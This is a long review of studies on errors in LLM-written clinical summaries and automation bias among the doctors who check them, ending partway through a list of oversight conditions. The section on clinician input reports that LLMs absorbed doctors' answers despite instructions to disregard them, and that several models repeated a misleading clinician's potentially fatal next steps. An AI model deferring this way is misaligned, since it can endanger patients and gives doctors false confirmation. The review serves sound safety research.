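In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), emergency physicians checked GPT-4's summaries of 100 visits to a San Francisco hospital. GPT-4 wrote each summary from a single note of about 800 words. Of the summaries, 47% omitted something relevant, 42% contained a hallucination and 10% contained an inaccuracy. 33% had no errors, compared with only 10% of those written by the older GPT-3.5. The hallucination rate is somewhat inflated because in 15 of the 48 hallucinations, GPT-4 had filled in words that were missing after identifying details were removed, which would not happen with a hospital's original notes.

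In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors check 450 notes. An LLM had written the notes from transcripts of 25 primary care consultations, using 18 set-ups. The doctors marked 1.47% of the sentences in the notes as hallucinations, which here include some contradictions, and 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts as omissions.

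The two rates are hard to compare because they have different denominators, and a transcript contains many sentences that nobody would put in a note. The same counts come to 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions per note. The doctors rated an error as major if it could change the diagnosis or treatment. Hallucinations were more often major than omissions were (44% against 17%), but major omissions were over three times as common, at 0.64 per note compared with 0.19.

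The number of errors depended heavily on the set-up. With a better prompt, major omissions across the 25 notes fell from 24 to 10. When the LLM extracted a list of facts before writing the note, major omissions rose from 24 to 47 and major hallucinations from 4 to 25.

Draper and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave seven commercial AI scribes recordings of eight acted consultations. Four doctors rated the severity of each error. Of every 1,000 errors, about 838 were omissions, 44 of them serious, and about 161 were false statements (hallucinations or inaccuracies), 29 of them serious. False statements were more than three times as likely as omissions to be serious, but omissions still made up 60% of the serious errors.

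Omissions outnumbered false statements by an even wider margin at UC San Diego, where physicians' free-text comments on 147 summaries raised 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations or other false statements. These counts include only problems that ten physicians noticed and chose to write down, so they are not error rates. Some of the omissions may be due to the tool's small context window and its early version of GPT-4, from March 2023. Kahl and colleagues note that physicians rated some summaries positively on the vendor's form but criticized them in the comments, so a hospital that collects only ratings will miss some of the problems its doctors see.

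### Newer evaluations

On simple tasks, newer models make few false statements. Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, tested an app from their own company, Careology, in which patients record symptoms, medication, weight and mood. Claude Sonnet 3.7 summarised these entries for clinicians, and a Mistral model scored 103 of the summaries. The average FActScore was 99.2%. Completeness averaged 86.0% and varied more than any other score.

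The team found that completeness scores were low mainly because the summaries did not repeat the patient's name after the first sentence, as the prompt required. Missing medical facts contributed little. The Mistral model also marked down one summary for dating an assessment to 21 November when the data gave 21 November 2025, although the two dates are consistent. Other errors were real, such as a wrong weight and an "upcoming" chemotherapy appointment that the patient had already attended. Nineteen clinicians and other staff at Guy's and St Thomas' in London also rated summaries, mostly favourably. Some complained of dosing errors, but the model had never received the medication data they expected.

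LLM judgements of completeness generally deserve little trust. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) planted one error in each copy of a clinical note and tested whether LLM judges scored the copy below the original. Eight judge designs achieved 0.79 to 0.94 (0.5 is chance) when a fact had been added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. Fox works for an AI evaluation company, which has a commercial interest in showing that simple judges fail.

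Clinicians who check likely omissions one by one confirm many of them. Lin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 hospital admissions. For each admission, their software selected the ten sentences from the notes that seemed most likely to be important and missing from the summary, and two clinicians judged them independently. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.64 of the ten as omissions, and both confirmed 2.84. Both confirmed at least one omission in 24 of the 25 summaries.

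The true number could be higher, because the clinicians saw only ten candidates per admission from each detection method. A full count would have required reading about 580 sentences for each patient. The true number could also be lower, because each candidate came with an LLM-written explanation that may have swayed the clinicians, and there were no decoys to show how readily they would confirm a false candidate.

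Omission rates also depend on what a summary should contain. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to label errors in summaries by Llama 3.3, with human-written summaries as a guide to what was important. The omission rate per sentence ranged from 9.3% for radiology reports to 61.0% for the notes used to write hospital discharge summaries. But the discharge summaries were only a tenth as long as their sources, so they could not have covered everything the LLM considered important. The 61.0% probably reflects a broad definition of importance at least as much as poor summaries. Hallucination rates varied much less, from 4.4% to 8.5% of summary sentences.

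Hallucinations sometimes outnumber omissions. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* reports 19 hallucinations, 10 of them major, and one omission at a hospital in Japan. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of those in these evaluations and probably make fewer errors.

### How clinicians' own summaries compare

Clinicians also omit facts and make mistakes. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. This is a strict standard, since a doctor can have good reasons to leave something out. Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that human notes contain at least one error and four omissions on average. The AI notes in their own data had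 a similar number of omissions, at 3.8 per note.

Four studies compared AI summaries directly with those of clinicians:

- *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* covers notes that emergency physicians write when they hand over a patient.
- *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) covers 100 admissions in San Francisco. The urgent care journal JUCM describes its results.
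- Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, compared 292 pairs at a Dutch hospital. The AI versions came from an Epic tool that used GPT-4o, and nobody edited them.
- Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, used GPT-4 and 70 simulated primary care records, each with ten consultations.

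| Study | Completeness | Correctness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency handoff notes | Clinicians 4.16, AI 4.00 (out of 5) | Clinicians 4.90, AI 4.52 (out of 5) | Usefulness: clinicians 4.36, AI 4.04 (out of 5) |
| San Francisco discharge summaries | Clinicians better | No figure in JUCM | No significant difference |
| Mehri and colleagues | Clinicians 5.0, AI 4.5 (out of 5) | Both 5.0 (out of 5) | Both 14 (out of 15) |
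| Shemtob and colleagues | AI better | Similar: raters noted 12 errors by clinicians, 11 by AI | Clinicians 7.39, AI 7.00 (out of 10) |

In three of the four studies, the AI summaries were less complete. In the fourth, they omitted less but were also less selective. Raters agreed that 91.9% of clinicians' summaries contained nothing superfluous, compared with 40.5% of GPT-4's. The raters also guessed correctly who had written a summary about 90% of the time, so any bias for or against AI could have affected their scores.

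Summaries with equal overall scores can still differ in ways that matter for safety. In the Dutch study, the overall score was the sum of completeness, correctness and conciseness, so AI summaries could make up for missing facts by being brief. Both reviewers said they would trust the summary in routine care for 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the AI ones.

These results show that an error-free summary is too strict a standard, since clinicians do not meet it either. An AI summary can fairly be compared with a physician's where a physician would otherwise write one, as at discharge. Even then, the physician's summary may not be ready in time, as only 300 of the 1,065 patients discharged from the Dutch hospital that week had a finished letter from a physician.

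None of the four studies measured what a doctor misses when reading a long chart for a few minutes, which is still the baseline for judging an AI summary of that chart. The studies covered single hospital visits or short records. In the study by Shemtob and colleagues, clinicians needed a median of only seven minutes to read a record in full.

### Why omissions take longer to check

If a summary contains 40 statements and the doctor needs 30 seconds to find the passage behind each one, checking them all takes 20 minutes. The doctor has to read the whole record to rule out omissions. At 250 words a minute, that takes nearly four hours for the median Wisconsin emergency chart of 2022 and nearly 14 hours for the *Moby Dick* chart.

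A shorter summary takes less time to check for false statements but not for omissions, because the search for omissions depends on the length of the record. If the LLM writes 20 statements instead of 40, a doctor who spends half a minute on each can check them in 10 minutes instead of 20. The search for omissions takes just as long as before and will probably find more of them.

Doctors don't have even 20 minutes. They usually spend about five minutes on a chart, which is enough time to check about ten statements. An emergency physician spends one minute, which is enough to check only two.

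The 30-second figure applies only if the passage exists and is easy to find. If the statement is a hallucination, the doctor may search for much longer and still not be sure that the record contains no support for it. The doctor can still disregard the statement or ask the patient about it, but when the summary omits a finding, the doctor has no statement to question.

Software also has more trouble pinpointing omissions than hallucinations. Bedi and colleagues' system caught 83% to 95% of the hallucinations by flagging 8% to 24% of summary sentences. To catch about 90% of the omissions from longer documents, it had to show the reader 62% to 72% of the source.

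The same team asked three clinicians to look for omissions without help. In 38 reviews, they found an average of 50.4% of the omissions that an LLM had labelled, and took 11.4 minutes per review. The two sets of documents averaged 52 and 115 sentences, so the clinicians could have read them in full. Some of the labelled omissions they did not find were probably unimportant, because clinicians and the LLM did not always agree on what counted as an omission.

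Doctors may not share the LLM judges' weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. This may hold when a doctor can read the whole source or remember the visit, but a doctor new to a long chart can do neither.

A doctor can also check quickly for a specific omission, for example by searching the EHR for "contrast". But each search covers only one possible omission, so the doctor has to know which ones are worth the time.

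### Which omissions matter most

An omission does the most harm when the missing fact would change a decision and the doctor is unlikely to learn it any other way. The cancer patient's reaction to contrast dye meets both conditions if the patient has forgotten it or is unconscious. A missing diabetes diagnosis is less dangerous if the medication list includes insulin.

Most errors are minor, so an average harm score is a poor measure of the few dangerous ones. Williams and colleagues had a physician rate the potential harm of every GPT-4 error from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The average was 0.57, and only three errors scored 4 or more. Two were omissions. One summary left out that staff had activated the emergency response for a stroke, and another left out the measured pressure in a patient's eye. The third was a hallucination that attributed vertigo to a likely stroke when the patient had a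 migraine.

Fox and colleagues also describe a check of 565 notes written by three commercial scribes. Of these notes, 31.3% had at least one verified failure. The most common failures were missing or wrong information about allergies and medication. In Asgari and colleagues' study, 55% of major omissions concerned the patient's current problems, and 35% concerned medical history, medication, family history or social circumstances.

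Clinicians often disagree about what is important. In Lin and colleagues' study, at least one clinician confirmed 141 omissions, but both clinicians confirmed only 71 of them. LLMs also disagree. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of the same details, their agreement was 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.66 when models had written criteria, but that comparison used different models and more details. A hospital should therefore decide which facts a summary must contain before counting omissions.

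Lizarazo Jimenez, Claros and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization*, interviewed ten patients and eight clinicians in England. The patients wanted summaries to include their daily routines, the people who support them, recent events such as a bereavement, and their preferences for care. The researchers then had five small open models summarise 72 consultations about an irregular heartbeat, and none matched the clinicians' summaries. The details the patients wanted can affect treatment. For example, a patient who lives alone and often falls may weigh the risk of bleeding from a blood thinner differently. An evaluation that counts only diagnoses and drugs would not detect that these details were missing.

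### Whether errors fall unevenly on patient groups

There is very little evidence on whether some groups of patients get worse summaries. At UC San Diego, one summary left out a patient's premenstrual dysphoric disorder, a severe form of premenstrual syndrome, although doctors had changed her medication because of it. The reviewing physician asked whether the LLM might be biased against considering women's symptoms. The concern is reasonable, but one case is not enough to tell, since some of the 46 omissions would concern women's conditions even if the LLM treated everyone alike.

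Ratings of individual summaries cannot show whether AI omits information more often for one group of patients, because that requires comparing many patients. Shemtob and colleagues' raters rarely perceived bias, and Ahmad and colleagues' experts gave consistently high marks for its absence, but they could only have spotted bias visible within a single summary, such as a stigmatising phrase.

Some groups of patients are probably at greater risk because of their records. Older patients have much longer charts, and several of the models tested so far did worse on longer records. Patients who have used many hospitals are more likely to have notes that the software never receives. Both problems can occur even if the LLM does not treat patients differently by age or background.

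Researchers could test for bias by changing only the patient's sex or ethnicity in a record and comparing the two summaries. This test would not reveal differences in how doctors write about different groups, so a hospital would also need to compare error rates among its real patients. If 47% of summaries for one group omitted something relevant and 57% for another, a study would need about 390 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, while the San Francisco emergency study had 100 patients in total.

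## Automation bias in clinicians who check AI output

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Doctors sometimes accept a wrong statement even when they have the evidence against it in front of them and time to look. Researchers first described the bias in aviation, and later in clinicians using software that advises them. A hospital that asks doctors to verify summaries needs to know how strong this tendency is and what reduces it.

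### Bias, complacency, trust and lack of time

AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, distinguishes automation complacency from automation bias. Complacency means monitoring a system poorly, especially one that rarely fails, as when a doctor signs every summary without opening a note. Automation bias means relying too much on a system's output, particularly under time pressure or a heavy workload. A clear example is a doctor who reads "severe aortic stenosis" in the cardiology note but still acts on the summary's "moderate". Most experiments record only whether an error got through, so their results don't distinguish the two, and the broad definition above covers both.

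Trusting a machine is justified when it is right more often than its user. In a trial that Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians would probably have done better by following it more often. A high acceptance rate is therefore not evidence of bias. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that evaluations based on measures such as trust and reliance often fail to show when AI is useful to clinicians. To demonstrate bias, researchers have to show that people do worse with wrong output than without it.

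Automation bias explains only the errors a doctor misses beyond those missed for lack of time, which can be estimated separately. In five minutes, a doctor can check about ten of a summary's 40 statements. A doctor who picks the ten at random and cannot recognise errors without checking will miss, on average, 75% of the false statements, however sceptical the doctor is. With one minute, enough to check two statements, the doctor will miss 95%.

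Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians. The researchers concluded that physicians may spend more time editing an AI reply than they would need to write one. In that situation, a doctor who doesn't check the reply may simply be busy.

Wrong advice can also mislead physicians when they think it comes from a person. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. It reduced their accuracy by a similar amount with both labels.

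### Wrong statements and missing findings

A doctor who relies too much on a machine can act on an error in its output or overlook something the output omits. Most experiments test the first mistake, but the second matters more for summaries.

The clearest evidence on overlooked findings comes from breast screening. In a study by Taib and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it, though they could see the whole image both times. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) reported a smaller effect across all cancers in its sample, with readers finding 81%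 without AI and 75% with it.

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists review marks that an AI system or another radiologist had placed on mammograms. The reviewers overturned 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) and found 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%). These counts combine AI and human first readers, and the difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

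When AI misses a cancer on a scan, the radiologist can still find it in the image. A doctor who reads only an AI summary can't see what it left out. If it omits a patient's reaction to contrast dye, the doctor has no reason to open the document that records it. Omissions also outnumber false statements in most evaluations of summaries.

Doctors can use an AI warning system for years without noticing the cases it misses. The Epic Sepsis Model, which is meant to warn of a life-threatening response to infection, was running in hundreds of US hospitals before anyone evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, a later check of 38,455 hospitalisations found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases. Clinicians had seen its alerts one patient at a time, so they could not work out how often it had failed to warn them.

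### What happened when researchers planted errors

In the best-known experiment, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

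*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a similar test with brain scans. Nine readers checked 20 cases for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI and once without. For scans on which the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm, the table compares how often readers rated the scan as unremarkable with and without AI.

| Experience of reader | Mammograms rated correctly, with a right and a wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, without AI and with a false AI finding |
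|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7%, 19.8% | 63.3%, 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3%, 24.8% | 60.0%, 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3%, 45.5% | 63.3%, 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies. It gave full protection in the aneurysm study, but each percentage in that study is based on only 30 readings. In the mammography study, even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of their ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. But every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the study does not show how the radiologists would have rated the same 12 images without one. Part of the drop in accuracy may reflect the help they got from correct suggestions on the other images.

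Reviewing AI-written text is closer to the task of checking a summary. In 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one draft misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a child's stomach bug.

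In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI drafts that contained four errors. Each error was missed by at least 13 of them, and the average physician missed two thirds of the errors. Only one physician addressed all four. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts without edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of them must have edited the draft and left the error in. A hospital that counts edits as proof of careful review would be wrong about these physicians. But Biro and colleagues had no comparison group that answered the same messages without drafts. Some physicians might have missed the blood clot anyway, so the two thirds of errors that survived review may not all be due to automation bias.

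*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan. The 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional resources and, if they chose, recommendations from GPT-4o. All of them had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three cases. The other half were the comparison group.

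Physicians given sound recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations included errors. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physician's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If these averages cover all six cases and the errors did no harm in the three sound ones, the loss in the three flawed cases was about twice as large, or 28 points for diagnostic reasoning. Participants did not have to look at the recommendations, but about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician.

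### Workload, fluent prose and rare errors

Hospitals buy AI tools to save time, but AHRQ points out that clinicians may have to review the output less carefully to get that benefit. *Socio-Technical Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (Elsayed, 2026) describes this problem in notes that software writes from recorded consultations. If a note looks good enough, a doctor under time pressure reads it less closely, and other clinicians may copy the remaining errors into later notes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify, and a summary of 359 notes is much harder to verify than a mark on a mammogram.

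Many authors suspect that fluent prose makes the bias worse, because a confident sentence sounds as if someone has checked it. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence. Sánchez found no study that tested it, and the warnings collected in *Large language models in emergency medicine education* come from opinion pieces and surveys. The closest evidence is a study by Umerenkov and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026). Physicians in that study agreed with a diagnosis more often when it came with an LLM's explanation, although the explanations contained errors. A direct test would show the same errors to some doctors in polished paragraphs and to others in a bare list.

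Rare errors are hard to catch because most checks find nothing. If one summary in 100 contains a serious error, a doctor who reads 20 a day will see a serious error about every five working days, and the other 99 checks will seem like wasted effort. Biro and colleagues suggested that this happened even in their short session, because 14 of the 18 drafts were sound.

### Trials in which AI did little harm

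Other trials suggest that clinicians can work with imperfect AI with little harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists diagnose 658 lung cases twice, with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. Accuracy was 91.7% with AI and 83.2% without it, a difference of about 450 correct diagnoses over 5,264 pairs of readings. Strict harm, in which a pathologist adopted a wrong AI output, occurred in 12 pairs (0.23%).

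The 0.23% cannot be compared directly with the mammography results, because its denominator includes all the cases in which the AI was right. If the AI had been wrong in 5% of readings, the pathologists would have had about 263 chances to adopt an error and would have done so in 4.6% of them, which is still far below the mammography figures.

The MASAI trial tested AI in routine breast screening in Sweden, randomising about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. If radiologists had been overlooking cancers that the AI did not flag, more cancers should have surfaced between screening rounds in the AI group, but the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

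Some doctors are also more suspicious of AI than of colleagues. In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, the odds of overturning a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI than when it came from a radiologist. Most of these corrections removed false alarms. The final readings were still less accurate when the AI read first (80.8% versus 85.0%), because it raised more false alarms than the radiologists did. One of the researchers works for the company that sells the AI system.

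Clinicians can give LLM output similar scrutiny. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of an LLM's responses. They usually identified such errors, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall when they used the LLM. But the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it excludes any hallucinations they missed. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of AI-drafted messages. They did not accept every draft, but this does not show that they rejected the right ones.

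Sánchez offers an untested explanation that fits both sets of results. In mammography and colonoscopy, the AI points to a spot that the clinician can inspect in seconds, but checking an LLM's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. If this explanation is right, summaries are among the harder AI outputs to check, especially when the error is an omission.

### Why planted errors can mislead in both directions

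Researchers plant errors because real ones are so rare that studying them would require too many reviews. If 1% of outputs contain an error, a study has to observe 5,000 reviews to include 50 errors. In the main test by Dratsch and colleagues, the AI suggestions were wrong for 30% of the mammograms, and 22% of Biro and colleagues' drafts contained errors. In the Pakistani trial, half of one group's cases contained errors.

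Studies that deliberately include wrong AI suggestions exaggerate the total harm if readers treat their results as averages for normal practice. For example, inexperienced radiologists reading mammograms were 60 percentage points less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but if 1% of suggestions were wrong, the average loss over all mammograms would be 0.6 points. These studies may also exaggerate how many errors get through, because participants know that no patient will suffer and may take less care. Researchers also tend to choose plausible errors, whereas some real ones are absurd and easy to spot.

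There are equally good reasons to expect worse results in practice. A participant who has just caught two errors is more likely to look for another than a doctor who has seen none for a month. Participants also know that researchers are watching them, and some studies remind them that the AI can be wrong. The test cases are only a page or two long, so participants have everything they need to detect the error, unlike a doctor with a chart of 58,000 words.

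The mix of patients also differs from that in normal screening. Half of the women in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had cancer, whereas Sossavi and colleagues assume 0.6% for a normal screening population. Readers who expect cancer in half of the images look at them differently. Studies with planted errors show that clinicians are susceptible to automation bias, but a hospital cannot use the percentages as estimates for its own staff.

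### How many errors reach patients

If *e* is the share of outputs that contain an error and *m* is the share of those errors that the reviewer misses, the share that reaches patients is

*R* = *e* × *m*

GPT-4 omitted something relevant from 47% of its emergency summaries in San Francisco. Physicians missed two thirds of the errors in Biro and colleagues' drafts. If doctors missed the same share of GPT-4's omissions, 31% of the summaries would still be incomplete after review. The figure would probably be higher for long charts, because the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study had the patient's message in front of them.

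The two factors are linked. As the software improves, *e* falls, but reviewers also become less alert, so *m* rises. If *e* falls from 10% to 1% and *m* rises from 30% to 67%, the rate of errors reaching patients falls from 3% to 0.67%. This is a large improvement, but less than half the tenfold reduction that would occur if *m* stayed the same. Complacency could cancel the whole improvement only if *m* also rose tenfold, which is possible only if reviewers missed 10% or fewer of the errors at the start.

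The formula assumes that reviewers never spoil correct output, but sometimes they do. In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, the second readers dismissed 13 of 316 correct cancer findings (4%) and raised false alarms in 55 of 998 readings that the first reader had correctly cleared (6%). A doctor might likewise delete a true but surprising fact from a summary. If *h* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils, then

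*R* = *e* × *m* + (1 − *e*) × *h*

Suppose reviewers miss half of all errors and introduce errors into 1% of correct outputs. If 10% of outputs contain an error before review, 5.9% do afterward. If only 1% do before review, the share rises to 1.5%. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but catching one dangerous error may well outweigh introducing several trivial ones. Still, as software becomes more accurate, a hospital can no longer assume that more review means fewer errors, and has to measure both how often reviewers miss errors and how often they introduce them.

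### Deciding before seeing the AI's view

An obvious remedy is for doctors to form an opinion before they see the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this order in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Seventy US physicians each worked on up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up for joint diagnosis. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other group wrote down their own answers, submitted them to the AI with the case, and could then revise them.

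The AI-first group scored 85% and the doctor-first group 82%, up from 75% before it saw the AI's answers. The three-point difference between the groups could be due to chance, and the trial was large enough to detect only differences of about ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

This result leaves open whether deciding first reduces automation bias. The AI alone scored about 87%, higher than the doctors' own 75%, and the researchers planted no errors. Following the AI was therefore usually a good strategy, which gave an advantage to the order that encouraged it. To test whether deciding first protects patients, researchers would have to compare the two orders in cases where the AI is wrong. Even without planted errors, the doctor-first group's scores on the final diagnosis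 and next steps fell in 12 cases after the doctors saw the AI's analysis, though they rose in 52.

The remedy also fits diagnosis better than summaries, because a doctor cannot decide independently what a summary should contain without reading the chart. A more practical version would be for the doctor to list a few facts that the decision depends on, such as past reactions to contrast dye before a CT scan, and then open the summary to see whether it covers them. This would help only with facts the doctor thinks of, and none of these trials tested it.

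### When the doctor's opinion steers the AI

If a doctor decides first and then tells the AI, the AI's answers can shift toward the doctor's. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's own list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's initial ones in 3% of cases when the AI went first and in 48% when it had received the doctor's answers, even though it was instructed to disregard them.

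In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how clinician input affects LLM diagnoses, using 61 published cases and 21 versions of eight LLMs. They gave each LLM the case alone, then with an expert's reasoning, and then with the reasoning of a fictional clinician who had not thought of the correct diagnosis. Expert input raised the rate at which the LLMs included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, though some of this gain came from copying, because the expert's input contained the answer. Misleading input lowered the rate by an average of 5.4 points. The drop was almost 30 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

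The misleading clinician also proposed harmful next steps. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that experts had rated as potentially fatal. Two newer models repeated fewer of them, 26% for GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting and 11% for Gemini 3 Pro.

A doctor may take the AI's agreement as confirmation when the AI is partly repeating the doctor's own view. If a doctor and an AI each miss a diagnosis in 10% of cases, and do so independently, both will miss it in 1%. If the AI always copies the doctor, both will miss it in 10%, the same rate as the doctor alone. Neither team tested summaries, but the same problem could occur with them. For example, a doctor who asks for a summary of "this patient's heart failure" may get one that leaves out the evidence for a lung disease.

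Lopez and colleagues tested two fixes. When the prompt said that the clinician was uncertain, three leading models regained the accuracy they had lost to misleading input and still benefited from expert input. They also ran each case 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. On average, this reduced the share of potentially fatal suggestions that the LLMs repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%. A simpler option is for the software to send the AI the case without the clinician's answers, hide the AI's output until the clinician has finished, and then show both.

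### Training, warnings and explanations

Training alone is not enough to prevent automation bias. All the physicians in the Pakistani trial had taken the 20-hour course, and errors in the AI output still misled them. But the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have reduced their effect without eliminating it.

The evidence for warnings is stronger. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with a similar design. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. The group that saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher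 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

That is about half of the 14-point drop that errors caused among physicians in the Pakistani trial, although the two trials used different models. The ratings for each case came from three other LLMs, so physicians could see from the warning which recommendations to doubt. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from these ratings and how much from the general reminder about accuracy. A physician who trusts a green light is still relying on LLMs. In a summary, a coloured light can mark a doubtful statement but not an omitted fact.

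Explaining the AI's output to clinicians has not reliably prevented automation bias. Bokov and colleagues cite a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically wrong AI advice reduced clinicians' accuracy, and images showing the basis for the advice did not solve the problem. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports a similar result with text. When an LLM's answer was misleading, physicians' own answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the LLM's reasoning did not help. That study's estimates are too imprecise to establish the size of the effect.

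### Loss of skill

Doctors who use AI every day may get worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez reports that Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI detection. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, 1,443 in total. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

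The study was not randomised, so the AI may not have caused the six-point drop within three months. Once the centres could choose whether to use AI, the patients they examined without it may have differed from earlier patients. If the AI did cause the drop, that would be alarming. The study also does not show whether the doctors would recover their skill after a period without AI.

No comparable figures exist for reading charts, but young doctors who always start from a summary may never learn to do a chart biopsy. AHRQ notes that people remember information better when they produce it than when they read it, so clinicians who let software write their notes may recall less about their patients. They would then be less likely to notice errors in a later summary.

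Loss of skill raises *m*, the share of errors that doctors miss. If 10% of summaries contain an error and *m* rises from 50% to 60% over several years, the share of summaries whose errors reach patients rises from 5% to 6%, an increase of a fifth, even though the software has not changed. A hospital that measured its doctors' performance only when it introduced the software would not detect this increase.

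## What makes a doctor's review count as oversight

A hospital can record that a doctor approved a summary without knowing whether the doctor could have found an error in it. The Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026), a briefing for a meeting hosted by the American Medical Association, describes the human in the loop as a position in a workflow, which does not guarantee meaningful oversight. According to the briefing, supervision works only if clinicians have the time, information and authority to question or override the software, and many current systems do not consistently meet these conditions.

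### Five conditions

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this reliably only under four conditions. The person needs causal power, meaning that some available action would avert the harm, and epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge to see the risk and choose that action. The person also needs self-control, the ability to decide on the action and carry it out, which exhaustion or tedium can take away. Finally, the person needs fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk.

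For a doctor who checks a summary, this comes down to five practical conditions:

- Access: the doctor can open the notes, results and images behind the summary.
- Time: the doctor has long enough to find an error that matters.
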